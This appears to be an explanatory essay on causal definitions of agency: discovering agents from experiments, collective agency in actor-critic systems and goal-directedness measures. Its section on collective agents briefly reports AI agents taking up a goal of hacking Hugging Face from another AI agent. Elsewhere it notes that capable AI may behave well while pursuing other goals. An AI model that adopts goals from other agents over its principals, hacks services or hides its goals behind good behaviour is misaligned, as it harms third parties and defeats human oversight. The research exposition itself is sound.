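| The cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 | Right, 30% | Left, 70% |
| The mouse slips with probability 0.75 | Right, 30% | Left, 70% |

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

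The answer can depend on what one counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. A program trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program.

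### From experiments to a labelled diagram

The experiments change a variable's *mechanism*, which is its probability table, payoff function or decision rule. A mechanised graph shows the mechanism as an extra parent of the variable. Each change has to last for many trials so that the mouse can adapt to it. The procedure for the mouse has four steps.

1. **Find the arcs.** The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, varies one and checks whether the other responds. This gives the arcs *move* → *position* → *cheese obtained*. She does the same with the mechanisms, and finds that the mouse's rule responds both to the slipperiness of the ice and to the location of the cheese.
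2. **Look for what the mouse values for its own sake.** She cuts the link from position to cheese, for example by feeding the mouse at random wherever it ends up. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. *Cheese obtained* has no arcs out of it to cut, so the response to the cheese's location passes this test.
3. **Check that the mouse adapts because of the consequences.** She cuts the link from move to position, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square. It stops adapting to the cheese's location, because its move no longer makes any difference.
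4. **Label the nodes.** An arc between mechanisms that passes both tests is *terminal*. Here, only the arc from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule is terminal. The variable at the receiving end, *move*, is a decision, and the one at the other end, *cheese obtained*, is a utility. *Position* is a chance node.

When there are several agents, terminal arcs also show which agent makes each decision. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if these arcs connect them, directly or through a chain.

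Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents must play a subgame perfect equilibrium after every change. They must also break ties consistently, since a mouse that switched sides for no reason would seem to be responding to something. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any deterministic rule. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arcs. Each connected group of decisions and the utilities they affect must belong to exactly one agent.

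The first assumption is demanding, because the procedure could not distinguish a mouse that ran to the right out of habit from a rock. Under weaker conditions, it can still find decisions if the changes matter enough to the agent to alter its behaviour, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

The last assumption rules out some ordinary cases. If a robot shares a person's utility but has to infer her preferences from what she does, the procedure labels the two as a single agent. The procedure can also miss an agent altogether. Suppose one agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, and the second learns the first one's rule and responds in a way that affects the first. The first agent then has a reason to choose its rule carefully, but its choice in any single trial cannot affect its own utility, so the procedure labels that choice a chance variable.

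### What happens when a variable is missing

The procedure takes the list of variables as given, and a poor list can lead to wrong labels. Suppose the experimenter records the mouse's move and position but not whether it gets the cheese. The mouse still adapts to the ice. *Position* now has no outgoing arc to cut, so the arc from its mechanism passes both tests and the procedure labels *position* a utility. The mouse appears to want to be in the right-hand square. Someone who relied on this diagram would expect the mouse to keep heading right after the cheese had moved to the left.

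If a diagram leaves out a utility, the label generally passes to its parents, and if it leaves out a decision, the label generally passes to its children. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether its reading is correct. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and without correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. They consider each labelling reasonable for its set of variables, and conclude that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the diagram includes.

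The analyst also has to say which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises this need for manual labels. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *discovering agents*, gives an example from Kenton and colleagues' own paper. In the recommender that earns its reward from predicted clicks, the model of the user seems to be a mechanism for the user's original preferences, but the paper draws it as an ordinary variable.

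An ordinary influence diagram of the recommender can hide an incentive. If the click predictor learned from past users, its predictions depend on how people react to political posts. The mechanised graph then shows this dependence as a path from the mechanism for the user's later opinions, through the payoff function, to the system's decision rule. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not that path exists. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the usual graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

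One can benefit from this without running the full set of experiments. An engineer who knows how a system was trained can often work out what they would show. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, commented on Zac Kenton's Alignment Forum post about the paper that the main value of such work is conceptual clarification, and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant.

### When several agents count as one

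It can be hard to say whose decision something is when AI agents act together. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal, hacking Hugging Face, that came from another AI agent and not from a human. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond are concerned that a group of simple agents could inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of its members has (*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, 2026).

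Their main example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and therefore the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each available action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility rises as that prediction gets closer to the actual reward. So neither part has the reward as its utility, although the system as a whole seems to pursue the reward.

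Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here. If an analyst drew the actor's choice as a chance node, the only path from the critic's decision to its utility would run through the prediction, and the test for an instrumental control incentive would wrongly find none on the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a smaller diagram, in which one decision affects the state and the state affects the reward, also describes the system. The incentive appears in that diagram, but they did not show why the replacement was legitimate.

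Jørgensen and colleagues supply a condition. The analyst first specifies how outcomes in the detailed model, and changes to its mechanisms, translate into the smaller one. She can then forecast the effect of a change by two routes:

- make the change in the detailed model, solve that model, and translate the outcome
- translate the change, make it in the smaller model, and solve that.

The smaller model is a valid *abstraction* if both routes give the same probabilities when nothing changes and for every change that has a translation. If the models have several solutions, both routes must give the same set of solutions. The group then counts as a single agent if the combined decision rule in the smaller model is always a best response for some utility. Anything counts as an agent if the utility is constant, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also changes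 in at least one case.

Suppose the actor's action 1 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. The critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 1 and 0.66 for action 2, so the actor chooses action 2. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 1. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every change to the state and reward probabilities.

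The proof relies on the critic predicting correctly even for actions the actor never takes, but the critic's utility doesn't require this. With the original rewards, suppose the critic predicts 0.26 for action 1 and, wrongly, 0.1 for action 2. The actor chooses action 1, the critic's prediction for that action is right, and neither can gain by changing its own rule. But the system averages a reward of 0.26 when it could average 0.66. A real system that explores too little could get stuck in the same way.

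A shared utility isn't enough to make a collective agent either. Jørgensen and colleagues use an example with the same structure as the two drilling crews without a radio. If each crew plays a best response to the other, "both south" is one of two equilibria, but a single decision-maker would always send both north. The two models have different solutions, so treating the crews as one agent fails as an abstraction. It succeeds if each crew assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would label the crews as one agent in both cases, because they share a utility.

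Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group resembles one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and forecast each country's pollution by treating the country as a single agent. The baseline forecast assumes that the changes have no effect. The average errors, added up over the five countries, were:

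| Voting rule | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Choose the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Let a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first rule uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly. The citizens' total utility has the same mathematical form as the utility assumed for the country, so the rule's success is unsurprising. The median vote is better evidence because nothing guaranteed that it would fit. Under the third rule, the result depends heavily on which citizen is drawn, so any single forecast would often be far off.

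### Does the answer depend on the observer?

These methods assume that experiments can reveal agency. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticize the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024.

The score compares two forecasts of a system's behaviour, one based on a stated utility and one that guesses at random. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the mouse example, there is no ice, and the mouse can smell whether the cheese is to the left or the right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast based on wanting cheese gives that move a probability of 0.8. The score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse does:

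0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the same utility predicts its behaviour just as well. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, the score needs no experiments. However, the rock in the pipe would get a high score if the analyst treated its size as a decision.

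Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern mice that cannot affect the outcome. If there is no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' definition gives a score of 0 in both cases, because every policy has the same expected utility and the best forecast is a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since the mouse's behaviour is evidence about its goal only if its route can affect the outcome.

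A harder objection is that goals can always be described more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or just something yellow. Defenders can answer that an experiment separates any two descriptions that predict different behaviour. For instance, the experimenter could put white cheese on one side and a yellow block on the other. But she has to think of each alternative first, and there is no limit to the number of alternatives. The objection applies equally to MAIDs, because their utility nodes also need descriptions. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables the analyst includes. They can still say that two observers who use the same variables and run the same experiments should draw the same diagram.

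### Two mice and one piece of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard object that single-agent diagrams treat everyone else as part of the environment. In their example, two mice move at the same time and each sees what the other does. Drawing each move as a cause of the other produces a cycle, but simultaneous moves need no arc between them, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a mouse reacts to the other's previous move, the arcs run from one period to the next.

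They consider a competitive version, in which the mice race for the cheese, and a cooperative one, in which both benefit no matter which one finds it. They are wrong to say that in the cooperative version one mouse's utility doesn't depend on the other's decision, since a mouse that stays where it is still benefits if the other finds the cheese.

Suppose the race has cheese worth 1 at one end and crumbs worth 0.6 at the other, and mice that choose the same food share it equally. If the second mouse always goes for the cheese, the first gets 0.5 by following it and 0.6 by going for the crumbs, so it chooses the crumbs. An observer who left the second mouse out of the diagram would wrongly conclude that the first disliked the cheese or couldn't smell it.

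Adding the second mouse as a chance node with the right probability table corrects this, so a single-agent diagram is good enough while the second mouse's behaviour stays fixed. It fails if the second mouse adapts. For example, if the first mouse started going for the cheese every time, the second would do better with the crumbs. A MAID represents this adaptation, which answers the part of the objection that concerns single-agent diagrams.

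Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) share other parts of this problem. The analyst has to assume what each mouse wants and what it knows about the other. The game also has two equilibria without randomisation. In each, one mouse goes for the cheese and the other for the crumbs, so a mouse that goes for the crumbs may still prefer cheese. An experiment can again help test this, because a mouse that prefers cheese should go for it when the other mouse is removed.

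Rajcic and Søgaard's complaint about intractable calculations also applies to MAIDs, since the work needed to solve one can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Dividing the game into parts sometimes avoids this, as in Koller and Milch's road example. But even when a quantity is hard to compute, it need not depend on who computes it.

One could try to avoid these problems by looking for goals inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to try: as AI systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals, because behaving well may also serve other goals. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable internal form. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's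 task from its weights. That program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because sorting data points is hardly a goal in the relevant sense, and other researchers look for goals in a network's activity while it runs, not in its raw weights. Kenton and colleagues' test uses only changes in behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether goals can be recognised inside a system.

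Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how agents behave together in realistic simulations, without assigning them goals in advance. They accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They also acknowledge that a simulation based on how people use AI agents today may not match how people use them later.
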